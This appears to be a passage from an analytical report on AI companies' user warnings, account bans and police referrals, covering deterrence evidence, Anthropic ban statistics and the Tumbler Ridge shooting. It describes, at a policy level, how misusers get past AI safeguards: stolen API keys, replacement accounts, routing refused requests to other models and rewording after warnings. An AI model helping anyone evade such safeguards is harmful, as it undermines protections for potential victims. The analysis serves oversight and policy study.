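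These effects are much larger than Twitter's 10%, but both trials measured a single click moments after the warning. Nobody knows what the men did the next day, or whether those who left went straight to another site. The warning also added a screen, while the men in the control group went directly to the entrance page. Some of the men who were warned may have left because of the interruption rather than the message. Showing the control group a neutral screen would have tested that.

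Evidence from a real pornography site covers far more people but is weaker. In 2021 Pornhub began showing a warning to British users whose search terms suggested an interest in child sexual abuse material. A year later it added a chatbot that directed them to an anonymous helpline. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, counted about 4.4 million warnings and found that such searches declined during the project. They had no data from before the warnings, so they could not show how much of the decline the warnings caused.

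NWG Network, a British charity that works against child exploitation, highlights a finding that a single warning was enough in 82% of sessions on Pornhub. New York makes a similar claim about drivers who get only one or two tickets. Both claims are flawed because some people would have stopped without a warning or ticket. Pornhub sessions are also tracked by browser cookie, so someone who came back on another device would count as a new session, and the first session would count as a success.

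Few users accepted the chatbot's offer of help. It appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for information about the support services and about 68 calls and online chats with the helpline.

### Informing, watching and threatening

A warning can tell people about a rule they did not know, signal that someone is watching them, or threaten them with a sanction. Most real warnings do all of these, which makes it hard to know why they work. The Tasmanian researchers came closest to separating them:

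| Wording | Main function |
|---|---|
| "It's a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18" | Informs |
| "Police may obtain IP addresses to track users" | Signals watching |
| "Viewing this material may be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest" | Threatens a sanction |

The image-sharing trial is the best evidence on the effect of information. When the warning stated the law, attempts to enter fell by 17 percentage points. Adding the animated arrest cut them by another 5, a difference small enough to be chance. But the text also implied a punishment by using the word "crime", and the warning's endorsement by Australia's eSafety Commissioner, a government regulator, may have suggested that officials were watching.

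Only the "barely legal" trial tested a message about being watched separately from a threat of arrest. Two other messages described harm, one to the viewer and one to the women shown, without mentioning police or penalties. Prichard and colleagues compared each message with no message, but not with the other messages. Most groups had fewer than 100 people, so the effects of two messages would have had to differ by about 15 points to be distinguishable. The trial therefore can't establish whether watching or threatening works better.

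The Twitter experiment mainly tests a threat, although recipients also learned that a stranger had noticed their tweets. The Facebook study combines all three functions with an actual penalty. Its larger effect may mean that people respond more to a small loss they have already suffered than to the threat of a larger one. That would fit the evidence on certainty, but the comparison is only suggestive because the studies differ in platform, rule and method.

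The three functions also depend on enforcement to different degrees. Information can help even if the company never punishes anyone, provided the user misunderstood the rule and was willing to follow it. A threat becomes less effective once people notice that violations go unpunished. An AI company could therefore expect an unenforced warning to work better on a confused user than on someone who already knows the request is forbidden.

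### ChatGPT's child-safety warnings

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced warnings for ChatGPT users who try to find child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* says the warnings are meant to interrupt the behaviour and direct people towards help. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the warning explains the consequences, and OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the user's access to ChatGPT for 24 hours. After repeated violations, OpenAI may impose longer restrictions and eventually close the account or report the user to the authorities.

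Such a pause goes further than an ordinary account warning, which only notifies the user. OpenAI's help page lists these pauses under temporary safety suspensions, which the company also uses when a conversation raises concerns about violence.

The new procedure closely resembles Facebook's treatment of repeat offenders. Facebook removed their comment, warned them and blocked them from posting for a day. If the pause follows every warning, as the announcement implies, the first sanction is small but nearly certain once OpenAI's systems have flagged the user and triggered enforcement. Heavier sanctions are less certain, because the company says only that they "may" follow and does not say how many violations would lead to them.

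Almost everyone who looks for this material presumably knows that it is illegal, though some may not realise that the rules also cover AI-generated images. The warnings therefore have to work mainly by showing users that OpenAI has noticed them and by threatening worse consequences. The offer of help may also change behaviour, but evidence from Pornhub suggests that few people will accept it immediately.

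The Lucy Faithfull Foundation and Joel Scanlan advised OpenAI as it developed the approach. The foundation runs the helpline that Pornhub's chatbot promoted, and Scanlan worked on both the Pornhub evaluation and the image-sharing trial. Newsroom America also reports that Scanlan independently evaluated "a trial of deterrent messages". It does not identify the trial, which may be the one at Pornhub.

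OpenAI does not appear to have published any measured effect of the new warnings, and the figures in its announcement concern detection. OpenAI estimated that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. A flag would be about twice as likely to be correct, which matters more if a wrongly flagged user can lose access for a day. One early tester, the video company invideo AI, said a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban.

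OpenAI could measure the effect of the 24-hour pause by introducing it in some countries before others and comparing how many users tried again. It would still block the requests everywhere, so the comparison would not allow anyone to obtain abusive material. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* explains that the law prevents the company from testing its models with even simulated abuse material. Counting repeated attempts would not require such testing, although it would miss users who moved elsewhere.

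The warnings also cover only ChatGPT. Developers who build applications on OpenAI's models are responsible for their own users' compliance, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*. Someone who gets a warning in ChatGPT might get none in another product that runs on the same model.

### Casual offenders with one account

Most people in these studies were probably casual or impulsive offenders. The Australian men were browsing a fitness website when they clicked an advertisement, and had not set out to find illegal material. CrimeSolutions notes that researchers recommend such warnings especially for people just beginning to look for such material. Many of the comments Facebook deleted were probably outbursts in an argument rather than serious plans for violence.

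The Twitter users also had established accounts to lose. Their accounts were about six years old on average, and half had more than 850 followers. Yildirim and colleagues expected warnings to have more effect on users with larger followings and less on anonymous users, but found no evidence of either. They looked for likely suspensions among new accounts, which Twitter was more likely to suspend, but sent the warnings to those accounts' followers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who open an account expecting to lose it.

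The Facebook and Twitter studies also could not detect substitution. Both followed accounts rather than people, so a user who behaved well on one account and continued the abuse on another would count as a success. A ChatGPT user facing a 24-hour pause could open a second account or try another company's chatbot within minutes. The pause may be enough to stop someone acting on impulse, but determined offenders who return under new names are harder to stop.

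A warning can even help someone who is deliberately trying to get past an AI company's safeguards, because it shows which request the system caught. Říčany's drivers mostly did not use their tickets to work out how fast they could go without a fine. Someone trying to get past safeguards has more reason to experiment, and can reword a request and try again much sooner than a driver would receive another letter.

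## Account bans at Anthropic and what is known of their effect

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, nearly eight times as many as in the six months before. A ban is much more severe than ChatGPT's 24-hour pause, and it is a loss to someone who has one account and wants to keep it, but people who expect to lose accounts can often get more. Anthropic's totals don't show whether the people behind the banned accounts stopped misusing AI.

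### How Anthropic finds violations

Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude instructed or specially trained to recognise particular kinds of violation. Several can monitor the same conversation while it continues normally, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). The company also compares uploaded images with fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material.

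Automated safeguards work less well when a user splits a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces, so human investigators look for the wider pattern. In May 2026, for example, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that investigators followed up and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

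Other cases begin with a tip. OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform, which led Anthropic to an account mass-producing fake grassroots tweets about Kenyan politics. Researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, alerted Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

Anthropic can block a request, as it did with the grant application, warn the user, or suspend or close the account. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that businesses using Claude through their own software get warnings based on the amount of violating activity across their whole account. After a serious case, Anthropic may share what it learned with other AI companies, governments and victims. It decides separately whether to report a particular user to the police.

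People can also lose accounts for reasons other than misuse. Anthropic bans users for opening an account in an unsupported country, so a student in China who uses Claude only for homework is breaking the rules. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists being under 18 as another reason for a ban.

### The ban figures

For July to December 2025, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans. All three figures then rose sharply, according to Anthropic's July update (2026). The table adds two earlier periods, which Anthropic (2025) covered in February and August 2025.

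| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic gives no reason for the jump in 2026. Claude may have had more users, or the company may have got better at finding violations. It may also have closed more of the accounts that resellers open in bulk. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one reseller network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. One propagandist in Bangladesh used 29 accounts. The 11.4 million accounts could therefore belong to far fewer people.

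The totals may not all cover the same violations, either. In 2025 Anthropic described these bans as enforcement of its usage policy, but since January 2026 it has also mentioned its terms of service and its rules on supported countries.

The certainty of a ban depends on the share of violators who lose their accounts, and nobody knows how many violators Anthropic misses. A rise in the number of bans therefore doesn't show that a ban has become more certain. If misuse also grew eightfold, each violator's chance of a ban would be the same as before.

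OpenAI's figures aren't a good comparison. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children in the first half of 2026, compared with 15,079 from Anthropic. Those are counts of reports, not of users who lost access. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of banned ChatGPT accounts but doesn't give the number of accounts in each.

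### Why successful appeals don't measure mistakes

The table's figures of 3% for late 2025 and 11% for early 2026 cover only bans that were appealed, so they can't be used as the share of all bans that were wrong. About 3.5% of banned accounts appealed in each period, slightly more than the share of New York drivers who contest a speed camera notice. People who appeal are unlikely to be typical of everyone with a banned account.

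Users who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal than users who knowingly broke the rules, so mistaken bans would be more common among appealed bans than among bans in general. Some innocent users won't appeal because it's easier to try another company's chatbot, so their bans won't be counted among those overturned.

Dividing the 42,000 overturned bans by all 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 gives an error rate of 0.4%, but this assumes that every ban Anthropic left in place was correct. Applying the 10.6% success rate for appeals to every ban gives a much higher estimate of 1.2 million mistakes, which is right only if people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did.

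Both calculations also rely on Anthropic's decisions on appeals. The company reviews its own bans and may reject a valid appeal. It may also restore an account after a real violation to give the user another chance. Some of the bans it overturned in early 2026 may date from 2025, and some appeals were probably still pending in June.

Companies can also correct mistakes outside the appeals process. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a reply to Madbaron mentions a mass suspension on July 5, 2026 that OpenAI dealt with through a general fix. If a company reverses thousands of bans that way, its appeal figures may not include them.

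The success rate of appeals more than tripled in 2026. Anthropic may have become less careful in issuing bans or more lenient in reviewing appeals. An independent reviewer could investigate which by checking a random sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed, much as New York's auditors checked camera events that the contractor had rejected. This review would not cover violators Anthropic never caught.

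### The 832 accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

They also gave each attacker a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds the attacker's threat profile, Claude's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential damage. Because these parts are added instead of multiplied, someone who built working malware can score fairly high without having used it on anyone. The score therefore measures how worrying the activity was, which can differ from how much harm it did.

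About two-thirds of the attackers used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it to move between machines inside a network they had already broken into, but they had an average risk score of 56, compared with 47 for the whole group. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, a smaller difference than one might expect.

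The share of attackers with a medium risk score or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. This rise could have happened whether or not bans were deterring anyone.

Suppose Anthropic bans 300 attackers in six months, 200 of them low-risk and 100 medium-risk or higher. News of the bans deters 120 of the low-risk attackers, while everyone else continues under new accounts. In the next six months, Anthropic bans the remaining 80 low-risk attackers and the same 100 higher-risk ones. The share who are medium-risk or higher has risen from 33% to 56%, even though 40% of the attackers have given up.

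That example is invented, and other explanations are at least as likely. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, and investigators may have collected more detail on dangerous attackers in the second period. Claude also improved during the year, which could have raised the scores of people whose intentions and skills hadn't changed.

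Guru and colleagues think attackers really are doing more dangerous things with AI. They point to a shift from preparation to work inside networks that attackers have already entered. They may be right, but that would be a finding about what attackers do with Claude. To show whether bans deter misuse, the researchers would also have needed to know who stopped after a ban and who came back. The data would not include anyone whom the threat of a ban had kept from ever misusing Claude.

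### Attacks through other people's accounts

Some attackers don't need an account of their own. A business that builds Claude into its software gets an API key, a secret code that gives the software access to the model. Anyone who steals the key can use Claude at the business's expense.

Anthropic's September report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and demands payment to keep it private. They took AI keys from companies they had broken into and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

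In another case, a single French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties, media outlets and their software suppliers. The activist used only stolen keys and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Switching between keys helped the attacks blend in with the key owners' normal activity.

A stolen API key hides an attacker in much the same way as a fake number plate hides a driver. Anthropic can detect the attack and trace it to a customer, but that customer is also a victim. Revoking the key stops attacks through it but may also interrupt the customer's legitimate business, and the thief may have other stolen keys.

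Attackers can also come back after a ban on the right accounts. When Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform for life scientists in May 2026, the operator regained access within days and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities.

Anthropic says it chose the cases in its report because they were notable and new, so they don't show how often banned users return. Users who gave up after a ban would be less likely to be included. The cases do show that a determined group can resume its activity after a ban.

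### What a ban costs

Someone who loses an account can either do without it or replace it. A person who is free to choose will normally take the cheaper option:

**Cost of a ban ≈ the smaller of the value of the account and the cost of a replacement**

The value of the account is what the user would lose if there were no substitute. The user could replace it with a new Claude account, a stolen key or another company's model, but setting up the replacement would take time and some work could be lost. The platform for life scientists already had a system that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude was likely to refuse them.

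In an invented example, an ordinary subscriber would lose $500 over the next year by going without an AI assistant, and a criminal group would lose $100,000:

| Invented case | Value of the account | Cheapest replacement | Cost of one ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber who opens a new account | $500 | $50 | $50 |
| Subscriber who can't find a good replacement | $500 | $800 | $500 |
| Criminal group that buys a stolen key | $100,000 | $200 | $200 |
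| Criminal group when stolen keys are scarce | $100,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The group with easy access to stolen keys gets 200 times as much value from Claude as the subscriber, but a ban may cost it less. Even if Anthropic were certain to ban it once a month, the group would spend only $2,400 a year on replacements. Evidence from roads suggests that the certainty of a penalty matters more than its severity, but this penalty is small enough for the group to absorb as a business expense even when it is certain.

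If each replacement account cost $5,000, monthly bans would cost the group $60,000 a year. A ban every two weeks would cost it $130,000 a year, more than Claude was worth to it, and the group would do better to stop. Anthropic therefore has to make replacements expensive and find them quickly. A longer ban on the old account wouldn't help, because the group has already abandoned it.

Some groups plan for losing accounts. OpenAI's June 2026 report describes a Chinese social media team whose planning documents for Facebook recommended creating backup accounts. A ban on any one account does little damage to a team like that.

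The formula leaves out some consequences of a ban. A banned user may lose a day's work at a bad moment or have to explain the ban to an employer. Anthropic reduces one of these harms by letting banned users export their data, although it may restrict what they can export. If the company also reports the user to the police, the possible penalty does not depend on the price of another account.

Identity checks are one way to make banned accounts harder to replace. Anthropic asks some users for a government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and says this usually takes less than five minutes. Honest users therefore give up a few minutes and some privacy, while a banned user who wants to return under another name has to find someone else's documents or someone willing to help.

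Anthropic also uses these checks in the appeals process. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* reports that, from July 8, 2026, the company could ask a small group of users with flagged accounts for ID instead of banning them immediately. According to Anthropic's September report, users who show signs of reselling Claude or of being in an unsupported country may have to verify their identity or lose their accounts.

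Determined criminals can get around such checks. One group in the September report had automated the process of passing identity checks at financial exchanges and online marketplaces to build up a supply of verified accounts. A criminal with a stolen key may avoid the checks entirely, because the key's owner already has an account in good standing. Stronger checks on new accounts could make stolen keys more valuable.

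### Deterrence, incapacitation and information

A ban can reduce harm even if it deters no one. The simplest benefit is incapacitation, which lasts until the banned person finds a replacement. If a group loses access for three days in a month, the ban prevents about a tenth of that month's misuse, or less if the group works harder afterwards.

A late ban gives an attacker more time to do damage, so delay matters more for bans than it did for speeding tickets in Říčany, where late tickets worked about as well as early ones. In one of the ShinyHunters break-ins, the attackers went from first access to stealing large amounts of data in only hours. In a case like that, blocking the request can prevent harm that a ban three weeks later can't undo.

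Both specific and general deterrence probably work best on people with a single account under their own name. The Facebook and Twitter studies suggest that small penalties and warnings can influence ordinary users for at least a week, but neither tested permanent bans.

The third benefit is that Anthropic's investigators learn how attackers work and use that knowledge to improve the safeguards for everyone. After the study of the 832 accounts, Anthropic expanded its monitoring to cover techniques common among the highest-risk attackers. When it banned the Bangladeshi propagandist with 29 accounts, it expected the person to return and built detection based on that person's habits.

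This benefit comes from the investigation, so Anthropic would get much of it without closing the account. A ban can even reduce what the company learns, because the attacker may move to another company's model, where Anthropic can't see the further methods and accomplices they might have revealed by staying. But delaying the ban gives the attacker more time to hurt people.

At least one banned operator, the one behind the platform for life scientists, came back. Anthropic then learned more about the operation, including how the platform sent sensitive requests to less restrictive models, which gave it more evidence to use in its next attempt to keep the operator out.

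### Measuring misuse after a ban

Neither Anthropic's totals nor its study of the 832 accounts compares people after a ban with similar people who kept their accounts. The company could make that comparison with the method researchers used in Říčany and on Facebook. If it automatically banned accounts for spam when their violation score passed a cutoff, researchers could compare misuse over the next three months by users just above and just below the cutoff.

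To measure whether bans reduce misuse, researchers would have to count misuse per person rather than per account. Otherwise every ban would look like a complete success, because a closed account can't be used again. They could look for replacement accounts with the same payment details, devices or habits.

Researchers would still miss some of the banned users' later requests. If 1,000 users who narrowly avoided a ban later sent 1,000 spam requests, and researchers found only 400 from 1,000 banned users, the ban would seem to have cut misuse by 60%. But if the researchers had missed half of the banned users' requests, the real number would be 800 and the reduction only 20%. Other AI companies could help by looking for the same people on their own platforms. OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan operation shows that such cooperation is possible.

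A randomised trial could test what makes a ban effective. For minor violations, Anthropic could choose at random between a permanent ban and a one-week suspension. Both would stop misuse of the original account during the first week, so any later difference in misuse would show what the permanent ban added. In a second trial, the company could require identity checks from a random half of new users whose accounts resembled banned ones. If the checks reduced misuse, that would support the idea that bans work better when accounts are harder to replace.

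Researchers should also count failed attempts to return. A banned user who tries and fails to open five new accounts has been incapacitated, while one who never tries may have been deterred. The user who never tries may also have moved to another company or to an open-weight model, which Anthropic couldn't see without outside help.

Anthropic couldn't responsibly leave people free to plan violence or share child abuse material to create a comparison group, so these studies would have to focus on spam and other less serious violations. The results might be of little use for understanding groups like ShinyHunters, since tracking registered users would mean tracking the owner of a stolen key instead of the thief.

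## Tumbler Ridge: a user detected and banned but not reported

AI companies can't run experiments on users who may be planning violence, so the evidence comes from individual cases. In the best-known case, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in June 2025 over content about violence and did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, that user, by then 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, Canada.

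### From the flag to the attack

OpenAI's software flagged the account, and staff reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, described these steps in a letter to Canada's AI minister after the attack. About a dozen employees read the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence, and some recommended contacting Canadian police, according to The Next Web (2026), which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI's leaders decided against it, and the company closed the account without telling anyone else.

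OpenAI's test for a referral was an "imminent and credible risk" of serious physical harm. The company told CBC News that the account had not met this test (Kulkarni, 2026, *OpenAI had banned account of Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter*).

The user kept using ChatGPT through a second account, although OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return. Nearly eight months after the ban, she took two guns from her home, where she killed her mother and 11-year-old brother. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, according to The New York Times (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured.

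OpenAI happened to meet with the provincial government the day after the shooting and did not mention the account. A day later it asked the province for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to The Canadian Press' *No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The company may not have matched the account to the shooter by the time of the meeting. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the second account only after the RCMP had announced her name, and then passed it to the police.

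### Where enforcement broke down

OpenAI detected the misuse on the first account and could act against that account, but attribution worked only in part because the company didn't connect its owner to the second account until it had a name to search for. According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), the company has not said whether its systems ever flagged the second account. Either the software missed a dangerous user, or it flagged her and a reviewer may have treated her as a first-time offender. Knowing about the earlier ban would have made the same messages look much more serious.

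The ban was a weak sanction because she could replace the account. By banning her, OpenAI also revealed that it had seen her conversations, but it told nobody who could intervene. OpenAI explains in its April 2026 policy that it handles most enforcement, including bans for violence, directly with the user. A ban makes sense for a spammer, who needs an account to send spam. But someone planning a shooting can carry it out without ChatGPT, so closing the account doesn't remove the danger.

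Deterrence theory is not much help here either. A $50 fine deters speeding by making it more expensive, but a person who expects to die in an attack has little reason to fear later punishment. A referral might still help by informing people who can visit the user, ask about guns in the house or arrange medical care. Its main purpose is to let someone step in before the violence, so it is more like incapacitation than a fine.

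### Whether a referral would have prevented the attack

Nobody can know what the police would have done with a referral in June 2025. Officers had dealt with the shooter several times before the attack and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*.

Earlier police contact had not prevented the attack, so one more report might have made no difference. But it might also have led the police to take the risk more seriously, because they knew her history and had not seen her conversations. OpenAI had the conversations but apparently did not know about her history.

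For a referral to work, several things have to go right:

**Chance that a referral prevents an attack = P(police follow up) × P(they can act, if they follow up) × P(the effect lasts, if they act)**

As a hypothetical example, if police followed up 80% of such referrals, found grounds to act in half of those, and had a lasting effect in 40% of the cases where they acted, a referral would have a 16% chance of preventing the attack. The chance of a lasting effect could easily have been low in Tumbler Ridge, because any intervention in June would have had to keep working until February. Still, if the danger is real, a 16% chance of preventing a mass shooting easily justifies a phone call. OpenAI's decision not to report the user could therefore have been a mistake even if a referral would probably have failed.

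Victims' families and survivors are suing OpenAI in a California court, arguing that the company should have told the police when it closed the account. The families filed seven lawsuits in April 2026, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September. The British Columbia government is also suing. OpenAI wants the cases moved to Canada, arguing that the police officers, mental-health providers, school officials and much of the evidence about causes are there, as MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports.

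The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes a ruling that should make the conversations public. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the judge issued the ruling on December 3 and set the release for December 8, with tactical and weapons information removed. Outsiders will then be able to evaluate how OpenAI interpreted the first account, although, unlike the reviewers, they will know what happened next.

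### A wider reading of "imminent"

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting on February 24. Two days later, O'Leary wrote that under its current rules the company would refer the June 2025 account if the account were discovered today. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the software's thresholds for flagging possible violence.

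In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). A few days later OpenAI published its policy on violence. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised the policy for never mentioning Tumbler Ridge.

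The published test is still an imminent and credible risk of harm. OpenAI judged in June 2025 that violence was not imminent, which was correct in the literal sense because the attack was almost eight months away. If the company would refer the same account now, it must be reading "imminent" much more broadly or giving more weight to how credible the danger is. The policy moves in this direction by no longer expecting users to state a target, means and time. But users and police can't learn from it how far ahead OpenAI is willing to look.

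O’Leary wrote in February that OpenAI had started refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which may have been before the attack. Her letter doesn't mention any review of older bans under the new criteria, though a company that lowers its threshold for calling the police has good reason to reconsider users it recently decided not to report.

People can also easily say they would report an account once they know its owner killed eight people. OpenAI could test that claim by giving outside experts a few hundred old cases, including this one with the identifying details removed, and asking which they would refer. The new threshold would look workable if they chose the Tumbler Ridge account and ten others, but if they chose it along with half the cases, OpenAI would have to report many harmless users to the police to catch one like her.

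### More than 200 referrals

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI said that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter and that these referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say which countries the referrals involved or how many led to an arrest.

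We therefore can't tell from the number whether OpenAI now reports more people than it did before Tumbler Ridge, though it probably does, or how often the company is right. New York's reports on its speed cameras give the number of recorded events, rejected photographs, notices and findings of liability, so outsiders can find the weak steps. A comparable report from OpenAI would give the number of users its software flagged for violence and the outcome at each later step, up to what the police found. It would also count the cases that staff considered referring but didn't.

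In the first half of 2026, governments made 28 emergency requests to OpenAI for user data. The figures for OpenAI's own reports to the police cover a different period, but the company seems to contact the police about possible violence far more often than the police contact it in an emergency.

OpenAI supported its claim about disrupted plots with links to two news stories. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His detention therefore began around June 20, before the third quarter, so this referral apparently isn't one of the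 200 from that quarter.

He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, this is a serious gap, because the replies could help show whether he was describing a plan, writing fiction or following the chatbot's lead.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, beginning in early 2027. It has not committed to including referral counts by country or the number of accounts it bans.

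### Anthropic's two known referrals

Anthropic reported two Claude users to the police in the second half of 2026. Both cases became public through police records and the press, and *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what is known about them. Anthropic may have reported other users too.

| Case | What the user wrote | What the company did | Known outcome |
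|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge (OpenAI, June 2025) | Scenarios involving gun violence | Closed the account without a referral | Eight people killed in February 2026 |
| San Francisco (Anthropic, August 2026) | Claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target | Told police and closed the account | No arrest or charge by September 4 |
| Bonita Springs, Florida (Anthropic, about six weeks later) | Threatened to shoot up the sheriff's office and later mentioned a new gun | Told law enforcement | Arrest and a felony charge |

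The man in San Francisco told a newspaper that he had been joking, and the woman in Florida told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. Either explanation may be true, but both users had named a target and mentioned a weapon, so the decision to call the police was fairly easy. These cases are little guide to what Anthropic would do about an account with violent scenarios that mention no target or date, like the one OpenAI had to judge.

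The speed of reporting varies. The San Francisco messages arrived on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic told the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. A delay of nearly four days could be far too long when someone claims to have a rifle and a target. The available accounts don't show when a person at Anthropic first read the messages.

Anthropic's privacy policy lets it disclose information to the police when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, and the company publishes no more specific threshold. Brinsa also describes a November 2026 study in which Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno asked chatbots from Anthropic, Baidu and Meta how their makers handle threats of violence. One version of Claude replied that police involvement would typically require a court order or similar legal process, although companies sometimes report serious material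 voluntarily. A user who relied on that answer would probably have underestimated the chance of a voluntary report.

### What Canada has proposed

The Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which covers chatbots as well as social media, on June 10, 2026. The bill would not require an AI company to report a dangerous user to the police. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to stop the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available, but the user would have to decide whether to contact it.

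Companies would also have to give a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, their criteria "if any" for notifying the police about such risks. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying it has none. Companies would also have to disclose how many notifications they made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The Government of Canada (2026) presents these requirements as transparency about reporting thresholds.

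These disclosures would help with OpenAI's missing baseline, since the regulator could compare one period with the next. But the bill doesn't specifically require a company to disclose how many users it considered reporting and decided not to. OpenAI's June 2025 decision would therefore not appear in those figures unless the government added that requirement by regulation.

Penalties for violations could reach 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and criminal fines for the worst offences could be higher, according to DLA Piper (2026). The bill is not yet law. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee will consider amendments in the new year.

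British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has asked for a change to the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable. Prime Minister Mark Carney responded in September that Parliament would address AI safety in the fall, but it was unclear whether he meant anything beyond the existing bill, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has gone to court to challenge the commissioner's order for certain documents.

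### The argument over a duty to report

Very few people who write about violence go on to commit it, so a wide duty to report would send the police mostly false alarms. Each one could bring officers to the home of a novelist or a frightened teenager, and a police visit can go badly wrong when the person is in a mental-health crisis. OpenAI made a similar argument after the attack, when it told CBC News that over-enforcement could distress young people and their families and harm privacy.

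Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal group, argues in an Epoch Times column on the bill that companies facing large penalties and vague duties will report doubtful cases to be safe. The police could then obtain private conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to read. He also expects people to avoid legitimate subjects such as terrorism, crime and their own mental health.

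Part of this goes further than the bill, whose listed duties don't include calling the police. But Neilson's point about incentives is reasonable. A company that has to explain its referrals to a regulator after a mass shooting will worry more about one missed report than about several unwarranted ones.

The loss of candour could also make people less safe. Someone with violent thoughts who fears a police visit may stop mentioning them to a chatbot, or switch to an open-weight model that no company monitors. The company then loses a chance to suggest a crisis line, and the police lose a possible warning. The number of users who would react this way is unknown and probably depends on how often they hear of people like the Florida woman with her "diary".

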